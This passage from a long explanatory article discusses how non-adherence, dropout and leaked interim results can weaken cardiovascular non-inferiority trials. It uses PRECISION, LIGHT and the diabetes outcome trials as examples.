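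Patients in the comparator group may also start a drug from the same class, since a doctor who sees high blood sugar in a patient on placebo may well prescribe one. If comparator patients spend 10% of their follow-up on a drug with the same 30% extra risk, the ratio falls from 1.30 to 1.26 and the chance of a wrong pass roughly doubles, to between 5% and 6%.

The risk of a wrong pass is higher when patients switch treatments in both directions. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which 10% of patients crossed over to the opposite treatment, and the chance of a wrong pass rose from 2.5% to as much as 8% to 10%. A hazard ratio calculation gives a similar result. If each group spends 10% of its time on the other group's treatment, a true ratio of 1.3 appears as 1.23, and the drug passes about 10% of the time. The main exception Mo and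 colleagues found is that the new drug can look worse than it is when patients stop taking it and then take nothing, or something worse than either treatment.

Patients who leave the trial altogether cause a different problem, because nobody knows what happened to them. Suppose 10% of the follow-up is missing from each group. Patients who left the comparator group had the same event rate as those who stayed, but patients who left the drug group felt unwell on it and had twice the event rate of those who stayed. A true ratio of 1.3 would then appear as 1.18, the same error as if patients had been off the drug for 40% of the follow-up.

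A trial can also end before a slow harm develops. Suppose a drug has no effect on the heart for 18 months and then raises the event rate by 60%. In a trial with 611 events that follows everyone for two years, three quarters of the follow-up falls in the harmless period, so the ratio is 1.15 and the drug passes the 1.3 limit about a third of the time. In a trial with the same number of events that follows everyone for four years, the ratio is about 1.38 and the drug almost never passes.

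The pain drug rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, may be a real example. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health*, a review, describes a trial in which patients on rofecoxib had 1.5 heart attacks and strokes per 100 patient-years, against 0.78 on placebo. The difference took 18 months to become statistically significant. The harm may have begun earlier, because a trial with few early events could easily miss it.

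### The faults add up

The table applies several faults to the same trial, one after another. It assumes that false events are equally likely in either group, that one in five events counted in the comparator group is false, and that the trial still runs until 611 events have been counted.

| What goes wrong | Ratio the trial measures | Chance of wrongly excluding 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.30 | 2.5% |
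| Drug group is off the drug for 40% of follow-up | 1.18 | 22% |
| As above, and a fifth of the comparator group's counted events are false | 1.14 | 35% |
| As above, and comparator patients spend 10% of follow-up on a similar drug | 1.12 | 47% |

The carelessness in any single row would not amount to a scandal, but by the last row a drug that the rule was designed to stop has almost an even chance of passing.

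A larger trial makes a wrong pass more likely. With the faults in the third row and 1,222 events instead of 611, the drug would pass 61% of the time, because the extra events narrow the confidence interval around the wrong ratio. The sponsor could compensate for expected dilution with a stricter margin. If patients are likely to be off the drug 40% of the time, a margin of 1.18 on the measured ratio would bring the chance of a wrong pass back to 2.5%, but a harmless drug would then need about 1,530 events for a 90% chance of passing.

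### Whom to count

An on-treatment analysis deals with patients who stop treatment by counting only events that occur while patients take their assigned drug, or shortly after. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every event in every patient and attributes it to their assigned group, whether or not they took the drug.

The advantage of intention-to-treat analysis is that it keeps the groups that chance created, which are alike in everything except the treatment. Its weakness in a margin test is that patients who stop treatment dilute the difference between the groups. On-treatment analysis avoids this dilution, but it compares people who tolerated one treatment with people who tolerated another, and they may differ in ways that affect the heart. If a patient becomes breathless on the new drug, stops taking it and has a heart attack six weeks later, the heart attack would not count in an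 analysis that includes only events within 30 days of stopping. Slides by TIMI (2024), a research group that runs heart trials, make a similar point about a large trial of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin. If a drug causes a side effect that makes patients withdraw, their absence is a result of the drug. Statisticians call this informative censoring.

Many trials also report a third version, the per-protocol analysis, which includes only patients who kept to their assigned treatment. Mo and colleagues describe an arthritis trial in which this analysis and intention-to-treat probably erred in the same direction. The trial compared continuing the full dose with reducing it when patients' disease was quiet, and allowed up to 20 percentage points more patients in the reduced-dose group to have a major flare. In that group, 45 of 121 patients went back to continuous treatment because their disease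 was poorly controlled. In the full-dose group, 9 of 59 had their dose reduced because their disease was mild or they had side effects.

The intention-to-treat analysis therefore compared two groups whose treatment had become more alike. The per-protocol analysis removed the sickest patients from the reduced-dose group and some of the healthiest from the other group. Both analyses found the reduced dose noninferior, but their agreement was weak evidence of noninferiority.

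Regulators ask for both kinds of analysis because their biases often differ. Schumi and Wittes report that the EMA requires success on both. The FDA advises planning both and warns that a discrepancy between them will need "close examination". Schumi and Wittes prefer intention-to-treat as the main analysis and argue that the way to deal with sloppiness is to run the trial properly. That seems right, because changing which patients are counted can't recover what a badly run trial failed to measure.

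### The language of estimands

Both analyses can be correct because they answer different questions. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which the ICH developed for all its member regions, recommends that sponsors state the question before they choose the analysis. It uses the term "estimand" for the precise description of the effect a trial aims to measure. The estimand has to specify how the trial will handle intercurrent events, which are events after treatment begins that complicate the measurement, such as a patient stopping the drug or adding another.

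For heart attacks on a diabetes drug, a sponsor could ask any of these questions:

- How many more heart attacks follow if doctors prescribe the drug, whether or not patients keep taking it? This is the treatment policy question, which intention-to-treat answers.
- How many occur while patients are taking it? This is the "while on treatment" question.
- How many would have occurred if nobody had stopped? This is a hypothetical question, and the answer depends on a model of what the patients who stopped would have experienced.
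- How many occur among the kind of patients who would stay on treatment in either group? Statisticians call such a group a principal stratum, and nobody can identify all its members, because each patient receives only one treatment.

The guidance also distinguishes stopping the drug from leaving the study. The estimand should specify in advance how to account for patients who stop the drug. Patients who leave the study create missing data, which no definition can replace. A sponsor that asks the treatment policy question therefore has to keep following patients after they stop the drug. If it loses them, it has failed to collect data it needs to answer that question.

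Fleming (2025), whose co-authors include FDA staff, criticises the guidance's influence. Sponsors of many trials now propose on-treatment, hypothetical or principal stratum questions for their main endpoints, and Fleming objects that these use what happened to patients after randomization. His objection is especially strong for a margin test, because a sponsor that can choose the question could pick the one that gives its drug the best chance of passing.

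In a safety trial, a treatment policy analysis can understate the risk to patients who keep taking the drug. Patients outside trials also stop their drugs, so a diluted ratio of 1.18 may describe what the drug will do to the population. But a patient who takes it for ten years faces the full ratio of 1.3. If patients stop more often in the trial than in ordinary practice, 1.18 is too low for the population as well.

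### PRECISION

The trial that best shows these problems tested pain drugs. One was celecoxib, which Pfizer sells as Celebrex. It is a COX-2 inhibitor, a class of drugs developed to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach than older drugs such as ibuprofen and naproxen. The maker of rofecoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, had withdrawn it in 2004 because of its effect on the heart. The FDA let celecoxib stay on the market but required a cardiovascular trial. Steven Nissen, who had warned about rosiglitazone, led the trial.

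*Cardiovascular Safety of Celecoxib, Naproxen, or Ibuprofen for Arthritis* (Nissen, Yeomans and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of a trial that enrolled 24,081 patients with arthritis and a raised risk of heart disease at 926 clinics in 13 countries between 2006 and 2014. The trial randomly assigned each patient to celecoxib, naproxen or ibuprofen, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. There was no placebo group because the patients needed daily pain relief. The main endpoint was three-component MACE.

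To count as noninferior, celecoxib needed an observed hazard ratio of at most 1.12 and an upper confidence bound below 1.33 in both the intention-to-treat and the on-treatment analysis. The plan called for 762 events across three groups, or about 508 for each pair of drugs. That is close to the 517 that the standard formula gives for a margin of 1.33 and 90% power.

Events and enrolment were slower than planned, and more patients stopped treatment than expected. After consulting the FDA, the investigators lowered the power to 80% and raised the on-treatment margin to 1.40. The new targets were 580 events for the intention-to-treat analysis and 420 for the on-treatment analysis. With 420 events, or about 280 for each pairwise comparison, a harmless drug would have had a 66% chance of excluding the old margin of 1.33 and an 80% chance of excluding the new one. The investigators seem to have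 chosen 1.40 because it suited the number of events they could expect to collect.

| | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Events per 100 patients a year | 2 | A little over 1 |
| Patients who stopped the study drug | 40% | 68.8% |
| Events, intention-to-treat | 762, later 580 | 607 |
| Events, on-treatment | 420 (revised plan) | 433 |

Patients took their assigned drug for 20.3 months on average, out of 34.1 months of follow-up, so they were off it for about 40% of the time, as in the worked example. 27.4% of patients also left follow-up early.

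Celecoxib passed all the same:

| Comparison | Intention-to-treat | On-treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib against naproxen | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.13) | 0.90 (0.71 to 1.15) |
| Celecoxib against ibuprofen | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.04) | 0.81 (0.65 to 1.02) |
| Ibuprofen against naproxen | 1.08 (0.90 to 1.31) | 1.12 (0.89 to 1.40) |

In the last row, ibuprofen just met the looser criteria against naproxen, with an on-treatment upper bound of 1.40. It would have failed under the original margin. It passed even though patients on ibuprofen had significantly more nonfatal heart attacks than those on naproxen (hazard ratio 1.39, interval 1.01 to 1.91).

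### The critics and the reply

An FDA advisory panel reviewed the trial in April 2018 and voted 15 to 5, with one abstention, that celecoxib's cardiovascular safety was comparable to that of the other two drugs (Pink Sheet, *Celebrex PRECISION Trial*, 2018). Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen of the University of Pennsylvania voted no. He pointed out that patients had stopped treatment, switched drugs and taken other medicines, and that the trial had not collected good data on adherence or accounted for events after randomization that might affect both patients' hearts and whether they stopped treatment. Terri Warholak of the University of Arizona had similar worries but voted yes. Judith Racoosin, an FDA safety official, said that Pfizer was "not always as rigorous as we would have liked". The company had not closely tracked patients' use of other pain medicines or recorded their specific reasons for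 stopping treatment.

The FDA's statistical reviewer replied that the planned analyses showed no excess risk and that further analyses were consistent with them. Nissen told the panel that adherence was typical of pain trials, and that he saw no strong evidence that it had affected the main result.

Dilution moves a ratio toward 1.0 but cannot push a harmful drug's expected ratio below it. If celecoxib were riskier than naproxen, its observed ratio of 0.93 would therefore need some other explanation, such as chance. Dilution could still have lowered the upper bound. If patients were off their drugs 40% of the time and both groups had the same risk during that time, a measured bound of 1.13 corresponds to about 1.22 for continuous use, still below the 1.33 margin. If everyone who stopped had switched to the other group's drug, it would correspond to about 1.88, but that assumption is unrealistically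 pessimistic because neither patients nor doctors knew the assignments. Records of what patients took after they stopped, which Racoosin said were missing, would show where the bound falls between 1.22 and 1.88.

The trial's investigators addressed the problem of patients who left early in *Strengthening the interpretability of clinical trial results* (Bao, Gaffney and colleagues, 2020). Over the 30 months of the main analysis, 4,065 patients had left early, and the trial had lost 10.2% of its patient-years. Bao and colleagues found that, to overturn the result, the event rate among missing celecoxib patients would have to rise more than 2.7-fold while the rate in the other groups stayed the same. A rough calculation gives the same answer. A 2.7-fold rate in a tenth of the follow-up would raise the celecoxib group's total by about 17%, which would move the upper bound from 1.13 to about 1.33.

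This is a good answer, although several of its authors worked for Pfizer. For missing follow-up to hide a risk, patients would have to be leaving the celecoxib group, and only that group, just before having heart attacks. But the answer doesn't address what patients were taking if they stopped the drug and stayed in the trial.

The more serious limit is the dose. Doctors could raise the dose of ibuprofen or naproxen for any patient, but the approved label kept most celecoxib patients at 200 mg a day. Earlier trials against placebo had found hazard ratios of 1.8 for 200 mg twice a day and 3.1 for 400 mg twice a day. When the FDA added PRECISION to the label, its *CDER Statement* (2018) limited the finding to the lowest dose, 100 mg twice a day, because too few patients had taken more. At that dose, the evidence that celecoxib is no worse than the two older drugs is fairly strong.

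### What a reviewer can check

To judge whether a low ratio reflects a safe drug or a poor trial, a reviewer can start with adherence. The share of follow-up time that patients spent on the assigned drug is more useful than the number who ever stopped, because that share determines how much the measured difference between the groups is diluted. The reviewer also needs to know what the comparator group took, since a similar drug in that group dilutes the difference too.

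A trial needs to report how many people left each group and why. Equal dropout rates are not enough, as Tchetgen Tchetgen argued about PRECISION, because people can leave the two groups for different reasons. Mo and colleagues advise investigators to decide beforehand which factors might influence both adherence and the outcome, and to record them for every patient, including those who stop. An analyst can then use inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients who resemble those who stopped, but this corrects only for the recorded factors.

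The event rate is the easiest figure to compare with the plan. In the cardiology trials that Greco and colleagues examined, the comparison group typically had about 17% fewer events than planners had expected. A shortfall may mean that the patients were healthier than expected or that clinics missed events, so a reviewer should ask whether hospital records show events that never reached the committee. Plotting the hazard ratio over time would help reveal harm that develops slowly, if enough patients stayed in the trial long enough.

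These checks are most useful while the trial is running, when staff can still call missing patients, as the late review of RECORD showed.

### Carelessness and intent

These problems can arise without a dishonest sponsor. Pain patients change drugs because they are still in pain, and PRECISION's investigators had expected many of them to stop. Deliberate misconduct sometimes leaves evidence. The PRECISION team, for example, excluded 106 patients as fraudulently enrolled and another 35 who had enrolled more than once. A decision not to pay for a third telephone call leaves no such evidence, and it affects the ratio in the same way whether the sponsor wanted to save money or hide a risk.

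The rule gives nobody much reason to check whether a trial was careless. A sponsor that discovers poor adherence can spend more to correct it, but that lowers its chance of passing if the drug is harmful. A reviewer who decides that a completed trial was too diluted to count is left without an answer about the drug, faces a dispute with the company, and may have to order another ten-year trial. PRECISION took a decade, and the FDA agreed to changes in its design during that time, so rejecting the trial for weak conduct would also have meant questioning the agency's own decisions.

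Before a trial starts, a regulator could set minimums for time on treatment and for retention. A trial that missed them would count as not having excluded the margin. Carelessness would then hurt the sponsor, as it already does in a trial of benefit. The 2008 diabetes guidance set no such minimums.

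## Looking at results before the trial ends

A two-step rule gives a sponsor a reason to look at its results early. A sponsor that runs one large trial for both margins can exclude the looser one partway through, apply for approval, and sell the drug while the trial continues toward the stricter one. This can save years. In LIGHT, a trial of the weight-loss drug naltrexone-bupropion, the first look came in November 2013, and at the rate patients were having events, the trial would have finished around late 2016.

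Interim analyses were common before the diabetes rule, because someone has to be able to stop a trial that is harming its patients. The two-step rule complicated them because the sponsor needs the interim results for its application, and the FDA has to explain an approval based on them, while thousands of patients are still in the trial.

### Keeping the results from the people who run the trial

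Most large trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who see the results for each treatment group. The committee tells the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and otherwise keeps the results to itself. Under the FDA's 2006 guidance on these committees, as summarized in the agency's notice of a 2014 hearing, procedures should keep interim data from the project team, the investigators and the sponsor's representatives, except for safety information that doctors need to protect patients.

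An application for approval requires a second exception, and sponsors usually handle it with a firewall. *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics of a randomized, placebo-controlled cardiovascular outcome trial* (Zinman, Inzucchi and colleagues, 2014) describes the firewall in EMPA-REG OUTCOME, the trial of empagliflozin. The trial was to run until at least 691 patients had an event. Partway through, a separate group at the company extracted about 150 events and combined them with events from the drug's other phase 3 trials. Only that group and the monitoring committee, which reviewed safety data every 90 days, had access to the results, so the staff running the trial and its academic steering committee did not see them.

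The sponsor also has to limit the errors that repeated looks create. If a drug has no effect and a trial tests it halfway through and again at the end, using a 95% interval each time, the trial will wrongly find a benefit or harm about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Statisticians therefore divide the total permitted error among the looks. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, the permitted one-sided error was 2.5%, and the data extraction used 0.01%, which left 2.49% for the final analysis.

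This problem arises when a sponsor tests the same claim several times, as LIGHT did with its planned checks for benefit or harm. Testing the 1.8 margin once and the 1.3 margin once does not create it, because each test concerns a different claim.

### Orexigen and the LIGHT trial

Orexigen, the original sponsor of naltrexone-bupropion, sought approval for it under the name Contrave. The FDA first turned the drug down because it slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, then asked for a cardiovascular trial with two margins, 2.0 before approval and 1.4 at the end. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reports the trial. Steven Nissen, who had also led PRECISION, chaired its steering committee.

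The investigators randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese patients at raised cardiovascular risk to the drug or placebo. The main endpoint was three-component MACE. They planned an interim analysis after about 87 events and a final one after 378, which gave a harmless drug a 90% chance of passing each test. A drug that truly raised risk by 40%, the margin for the final analysis, would have had a 38% chance of passing the interim test.

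Under the plan, only a small team at Orexigen would see the first results, and only to prepare the application. The FDA agreed to keep them confidential until the trial ended. In January 2014, two months after the monitoring committee released the data, Orexigen warned in a press release that public disclosure might jeopardize the trial and force the company to run costly new studies.

By the time the FDA approved the drug on September 10, 2014, it had concluded that far more people knew the results than the application required. According to Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study*, Orexigen had broken its data access agreement by sharing the results widely within the company and with outside business partners. The FDA ruled that Orexigen could no longer use LIGHT to exclude the 1.4 margin and ordered a new trial, but encouraged the company to finish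 LIGHT. The breach did not block approval, which earned Orexigen $30 million from its partner, Takeda, according to BioCentury's *Contrave naltrexone SR/bupropion SR regulatory update*.

In March 2015 Orexigen made the results public through a patent and a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Patients on the drug had 35 events and those on placebo had 59, for a hazard ratio of 0.59 with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.90. The patent claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk, and news reports treated the hazard ratio as evidence of a benefit.

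The steering committee recommended ending the trial on May 12, and both companies agreed. Nissen said the committee did not want to stop but had no choice after Orexigen published the earlier analysis, according to TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*. The steering committee also released the results of the planned halfway analysis, to correct the impression that the drug protected the heart. The monitoring committee's analysts had completed that analysis on March 3, in the same month that Orexigen published the earlier one.

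### Why 0.59 was weak evidence of benefit

The first interval lies below 1.0, so it passes the ordinary test for benefit. If the drug had no effect, fewer than one early look in a hundred would produce a ratio this low. But the investigators had planned this analysis only to exclude a ratio of 2.0. They had scheduled their first test for benefit at the halfway point, with a 99.7% interval, because a claim based on early data needs stronger evidence. Applying the same error-spending schedule at 94 events would give an interval of roughly 0.23 to 1.5, which includes both a large benefit and a substantial harm. If 12 of the placebo group's events had occurred in the drug group instead, each group would have had 47 events.

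The details also made a real benefit unlikely. Much of the difference came from cardiovascular deaths, with 5 in the drug group and 19 in the placebo group. Among patients who had already stopped their assigned treatment, there was 1 death in the drug group and 12 in the placebo group. It is hard to see how a drug could protect people so strongly after they stop taking it. While patients were on treatment, the hazard ratio was 0.71 (confidence interval 0.41 to 1.22).

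The later results were much closer to 1.0. The published intervals for the later analyses are at the 99.7% level, so the last column of the table gives approximate 95% intervals calculated from the event counts.

| Analysis | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Hazard ratio | Published interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look | 35 | 59 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.90 |
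| Halfway | 90 | 102 | 0.88 | 0.57 to 1.34 | 0.66 to 1.17 |
| When the trial stopped | 119 | 124 | 0.95 | 0.65 to 1.38 | 0.74 to 1.22 |

After the first look, there were 84 events on the drug and 65 on placebo (the last row minus the first). The ratio for that period was about 1.3, with an interval from roughly 0.93 to 1.8. This is no stronger as evidence of harm than the first result was as evidence of benefit, but it shows how much an estimate based on about a hundred events can change.

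In the last row, both upper bounds are below 1.4. Nissen and colleagues still declined to say that the trial had excluded the margin, because the plan did not allow an early pass on that test and the trial had ended unexpectedly. A better reason for caution is that patients took the drug for a median of 18 weeks but were followed for a median of 121, partly because the plan made them stop treatment if they had not lost at least 2% of their weight by week 16. Including so much time off the drug can dilute any harm it causes, which helps a harmful drug pass. In the on-treatment analysis, the 95% upper bound was about 1.5, above the margin, so LIGHT might not have produced a clear answer even if Orexigen had kept the interim results secret.

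### How a leak damages the remaining months

If results leak, patients who learn that the drug seems to protect the heart may leave the trial if they suspect they are on placebo, or ask their own doctor for the drug once it is on sale. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a set of reporting standards for trials that plan changes partway through, warns that leaked results can also change how staff treat patients, report harms and judge outcomes.

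Blinding does not fully prevent this, because doctors can sometimes guess who is on the drug. In LIGHT, 14.2% of patients on naltrexone-bupropion stopped treatment because of stomach and bowel problems, compared with 1.9% on placebo. A doctor who had read about the interim hazard ratio of 0.59 might be slower to suspect a heart attack in a nauseated patient with chest pain.

For example, suppose a drug truly raises risk by 40% and its results leak after a quarter of the trial's 378 planned events. If placebo patients then spend 20% of their remaining follow-up on the drug, the ratio for the rest of the trial falls from 1.40 to 1.30, and the chance of wrongly excluding the 1.4 margin rises from 2.5% to about 8%. If clinics also fail to report one in ten events among patients on the drug, that chance rises to about 26%. A leaked result that suggested harm could have the opposite effect, because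 patients would stop taking a safe drug and doctors would look harder for heart attacks among those who kept taking it.

A reviewer cannot easily correct for a leak afterwards, because a change in the hazard ratio might come from changed behaviour, chance, or an effect of the drug that varies over time. In LIGHT, the ratio had risen from 0.59 to 0.88 before Orexigen published anything, although some people inside and outside the company had known the first result for months.

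### How much the FDA should publish

When the FDA approves a drug, the law requires it to release a summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind the decision. If those data come from an unfinished trial, full disclosure could ruin the trial. The FDA faced this problem in March 2013 with the diabetes drug alogliptin, whose trial, EXAMINE, was still running. It announced that the trial had excluded the required margin but withheld the hazard ratio, the confidence interval and the event counts until it had reviewed the final results.

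Outsiders could learn little from the announcement. When a trial with 87 events excludes a margin of 2.0, they can work out that the observed ratio was below 1.31, but a protective, harmless or mildly harmful drug could produce that result.

The agency held a public hearing on the subject on August 11, 2014, a month before it approved Contrave. Pink Sheet's *Orexigen's Big Plans On Hold As FDA Hashes Out Post-Marketing Requirements* reported that discussions about the interim data had already delayed that approval by three months. Pink Sheet's *Cardiovascular Outcomes Data Transparency Vexes FDA, Sponsors* (2014) reported that the same issue had apparently delayed the diabetes drug lixisenatide.

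BioCentury's *FDA discusses interim disclosure in CV outcomes trials* (2014) reports that participants agreed the FDA could safely say whether a trial had met the standard for approval, but that releasing the hazard ratio or its confidence interval could slow enrolment and bias the trial. Pink Sheet's *CV Trial Interim Data Disclosures Need FDA Guidance, Stakeholders Say* describes two ways of handling the data that they considered. A firewalled group of employees could see the results, or the monitoring committee could tell the sponsor and the FDA only that the trial had excluded the risk margin.

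The second option is safer because the sponsor has nothing to leak. But the FDA would approve a drug without examining the data itself, which would be hard to defend if the committee had made a mistake. Pink Sheet's *Building An Outcomes Trial 'Firewall'* points out that firewalls are especially difficult at small companies. European regulators also have doubts about firewalls. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials*, a review of advice from the European Medicines Agency, says it is best to avoid involving the sponsor in interim decisions, and treats firewalled company staff as an unresolved difficulty.

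The argument against keeping interim results secret is that doctors prescribe the drug without seeing the best estimate of its risk. Steven Marso, a cardiologist at the hearing, urged the FDA to have the "courage of conviction" to get by with less information (Tiver, 2014). Lisa LaVange of the FDA replied that the agency would consider it but could not take safety lightly. LIGHT is a strong argument for temporary secrecy, because doctors who relied on its first estimate would have prescribed the trial's drug to protect the heart.

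Reporting of safeguards against bias from interim analyses has been slow to improve. The ACE statement cites two reviews of adaptive trials in which 76% and 60% of the trials did not disclose their safeguards, and it asks investigators to describe them.

### Two approaches in the diabetes trials

*Canagliflozin and Heart Failure in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* reports that the sponsor of canagliflozin unblinded interim data from CANVAS for its application. The sponsor then planned to analyse that trial together with the later CANVAS-R, after at least 688 events and at least 78 weeks of follow-up for the last patient to join. CANVAS-R added events that nobody had seen at the time of the application, but the early CANVAS events still counted in the combined analysis. The new trial could therefore reduce the influence of the first look but not remove it.

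SUSTAIN-6, the semaglutide trial, avoided the problem because it ended before the sponsor applied. The FDA describes a plan to continue the trial until 122 events had occurred or two years had passed since the last patient joined, whichever came later. The sponsor could then publish all the results without harming an ongoing trial, but it had to finish the trial before applying.

### The replacement trial, more than a decade later

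The FDA's order for a new Contrave trial required the final data by January 2022. European regulators approved the drug as Mysimba in March 2015 and also required a cardiovascular trial. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Scientific conclusions*, the second trial, CONVENE, ended early in 2016, and the company had still not begun a third by November 2019.

In December 2020 the company argued that the planned trial was no longer feasible, because about 80% of American patients stopped the drug within four months. It proposed searching existing health records instead, but the agency refused because such a study would not answer the question about long-term risk. The agency also rejected a 2022 plan for a randomized trial, partly because of its size and statistical methods.

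The current trial, INFORMUS, began in January 2024. Currax, which now owns the drug, sponsors the trial and plans to enrol 8,600 patients, according to FindATrial's *Combining Naltrexone and Bupropion to Assess Cardiovascular Risks in Obese Patients*. The trial had enrolled 2,825 by January 31, 2025. The European agency accepted it as the replacement and set a deadline of December 31, 2028 for the results. In December 2025 the American registry listed the trial as ongoing, with a completion date of January 31, 2029, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06098079*. That date is a month after the European deadline and more than 14 years after the FDA approved the drug.

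Until the results arrive, the European agency wants patients to stop the drug after a year unless they have kept off at least 5% of their starting weight. It has warned that it will consider more than the margin test when it judges INFORMUS, and that imprecise estimates, short follow-up or remaining bias could count against the drug. In March 2026, Currax's *CONTRAVE Given the Highest Recommendation by Joint TOS/OMA/OAC Expert Guidance Statement* (2026) still told patients that "it is not known" whether the drug changes their risk of heart problems or stroke.

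In an editorial quoted in AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty called approval on interim safety data "a carefully drawn compromise, not an entitlement." They warned that repeated breaches might force the FDA to require complete safety trials before approval. Orexigen could no longer use LIGHT after its breach, but the drug stayed on the market and patients kept taking it without the answer the trial was meant to provide.

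## What the diabetes trials found

When the FDA wrote the 2008 rule, no diabetes drug had been shown to protect the heart, and the agency expected new ones to have no effect on it. A briefing for an FDA advisory panel (FDA 2023) states this assumption as a true hazard ratio of 1.0. Over the next decade or so, sponsors ran 18 large trials, mainly to exclude harm. All 18 excluded both margins, and seven showed that the drug reduced MACE.

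Most of the drugs belong to three classes. DPP-4 inhibitors are pills that slow the breakdown of GLP-1, a gut hormone that prompts the pancreas to release insulin after a meal. GLP-1 receptor agonists, which are usually injected, imitate the hormone. SGLT2 inhibitors are pills that make the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine.

The table adds a nineteenth trial, FREEDOM, whose drug the FDA refused to approve. The GLP-1 figures come from the FDA's 2023 briefing. The hazard ratios for SAVOR-TIMI, EXAMINE, TECOS and EMPA-REG OUTCOME come from Schnell and colleagues, and the remaining figures are the trials' published results.

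| Trial | Drug and class | Patients | Events | Hazard ratio (interval) | Margins excluded | Fewer MACE shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53 | Saxagliptin, DPP-4 | 16,492 | 1,222 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) | 1.8 and 1.3 | No |
| EXAMINE | Alogliptin, DPP-4 | 5,380 | 621 | 0.96 (up to 1.16) | 1.8 and 1.3 | No |
| TECOS | Sitagliptin, DPP-4 | 14,671 | 1,690 | 0.98 (0.89 to 1.08) | 1.8 and 1.3 | No |
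| CARMELINA | Linagliptin, DPP-4 | 6,979 | 854 | 1.02 (0.89 to 1.17) | 1.8 and 1.3 | No |
| CAROLINA | Linagliptin, DPP-4 | 6,033 | 718 | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14) | 1.8 and 1.3 | No |
| ELIXA | Lixisenatide, GLP-1 | 6,068 | 805 | 1.02 (0.89 to 1.17) | 1.8 and 1.3 | No |
| LEADER | Liraglutide, GLP-1 | 9,340 | 1,302 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) | 1.8 and 1.3 | Yes |
| SUSTAIN-6 | Semaglutide injection, GLP-1 | 3,297 | 254 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.95) | 1.8 and 1.3 | Yes |
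| PIONEER 6 | Semaglutide pill, GLP-1 | 3,183 | 137 | 0.79 (0.57 to 1.11) | 1.8 and 1.3 | No |
| EXSCEL | Weekly exenatide, GLP-1 | 14,752 | 1,744 | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.00) | 1.8 and 1.3 | No |
| HARMONY | Albiglutide, GLP-1 | 9,463 | 766 | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.90) | 1.8 and 1.3 | Yes |
| REWIND | Dulaglutide, GLP-1 | 9,901 | 1,257 | 0.88 (0.79 to 0.99) | 1.8 and 1.3 | Yes |
| AMPLITUDE-O | Efpeglenatide, GLP-1 | 4,076 | 314 | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) | 1.8 and 1.3 | Yes |
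| EMPA-REG OUTCOME | Empagliflozin, SGLT2 | 7,020 | 772 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) | 1.8 and 1.3 | Yes |
| CANVAS | Canagliflozin, SGLT2 | 10,142 | 1,011 | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.97) | 1.8 and 1.3 | Yes |
| DECLARE | Dapagliflozin, SGLT2 | 17,160 | 1,559 | 0.93 (0.84 to 1.03) | 1.8 and 1.3 | No |
| VERTIS CV | Ertugliflozin, SGLT2 | 8,246 | 980 | 0.97 (0.85 to 1.11) | 1.8 and 1.3 | No |
| DEVOTE | Insulin degludec | 7,637 | 681 | 0.91 (0.78 to 1.06) | 1.8 and 1.3 | No |
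| FREEDOM | Exenatide implant, GLP-1 | 4,156 | 154 | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.70) | 1.8 only | No |

TECOS and ELIXA counted hospital admissions for unstable angina as well as the usual three events. CAROLINA compared linagliptin with glimepiride, a sulfonylurea, and DEVOTE compared two insulins. The other trials compared the drug with placebo, though doctors could add other diabetes drugs in either group. A few intervals have a confidence level slightly above 95% because of interim analyses.

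The highest upper bound among the first 18 trials is 1.17, so all of them would have passed even at 1.2, the strict end of the range the 2008 panel discussed.

CAROLINA also helps answer whether sulfonylureas harm the heart, which doctors had suspected since the UGDP trial of tolbutamide in 1970. Linagliptin did about as well as placebo in CARMELINA and about as well as glimepiride, a sulfonylurea, in CAROLINA. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an estimate of 1.04 for glimepiride against placebo, with an interval from about 0.85 to 1.27. The estimate is rough because the two trials enrolled different kinds of patients, but it is much more reassuring than anything available in 2008.

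### Benefits in trials built to exclude harm

A sponsor that passes the 1.3 test can then test whether the whole interval lies below 1.0. The second test carries no statistical penalty, because an interval wholly below 1.0 is also below 1.3. Several sponsors planned their trials this way.

EMPA-REG OUTCOME was the first to show a cardiovascular benefit. MACE occurred in 10.5% of patients on empagliflozin and 12.1% on placebo, and the upper confidence bound on the hazard ratio was 0.99, just below 1. If the true ratio was 0.86, a trial of this size had only about an even chance of showing a benefit. The evidence was stronger for the separate outcomes. Cardiovascular deaths fell by 38% (hazard ratio 0.62, interval 0.49 to 0.77), a difference that chance alone would produce in fewer than one in ten thousand trials. Hospital admissions for heart failure fell by 35% (0.65, 0.50 to 0.85).

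Later trials of SGLT2 inhibitors confirmed the heart failure result better than the result on deaths. CANVAS, DECLARE and VERTIS CV each found roughly 30% fewer admissions for heart failure, but none found a statistically significant fall in cardiovascular deaths. Empagliflozin may differ from the others, though chance probably also inflated its first estimate of the benefit somewhat.

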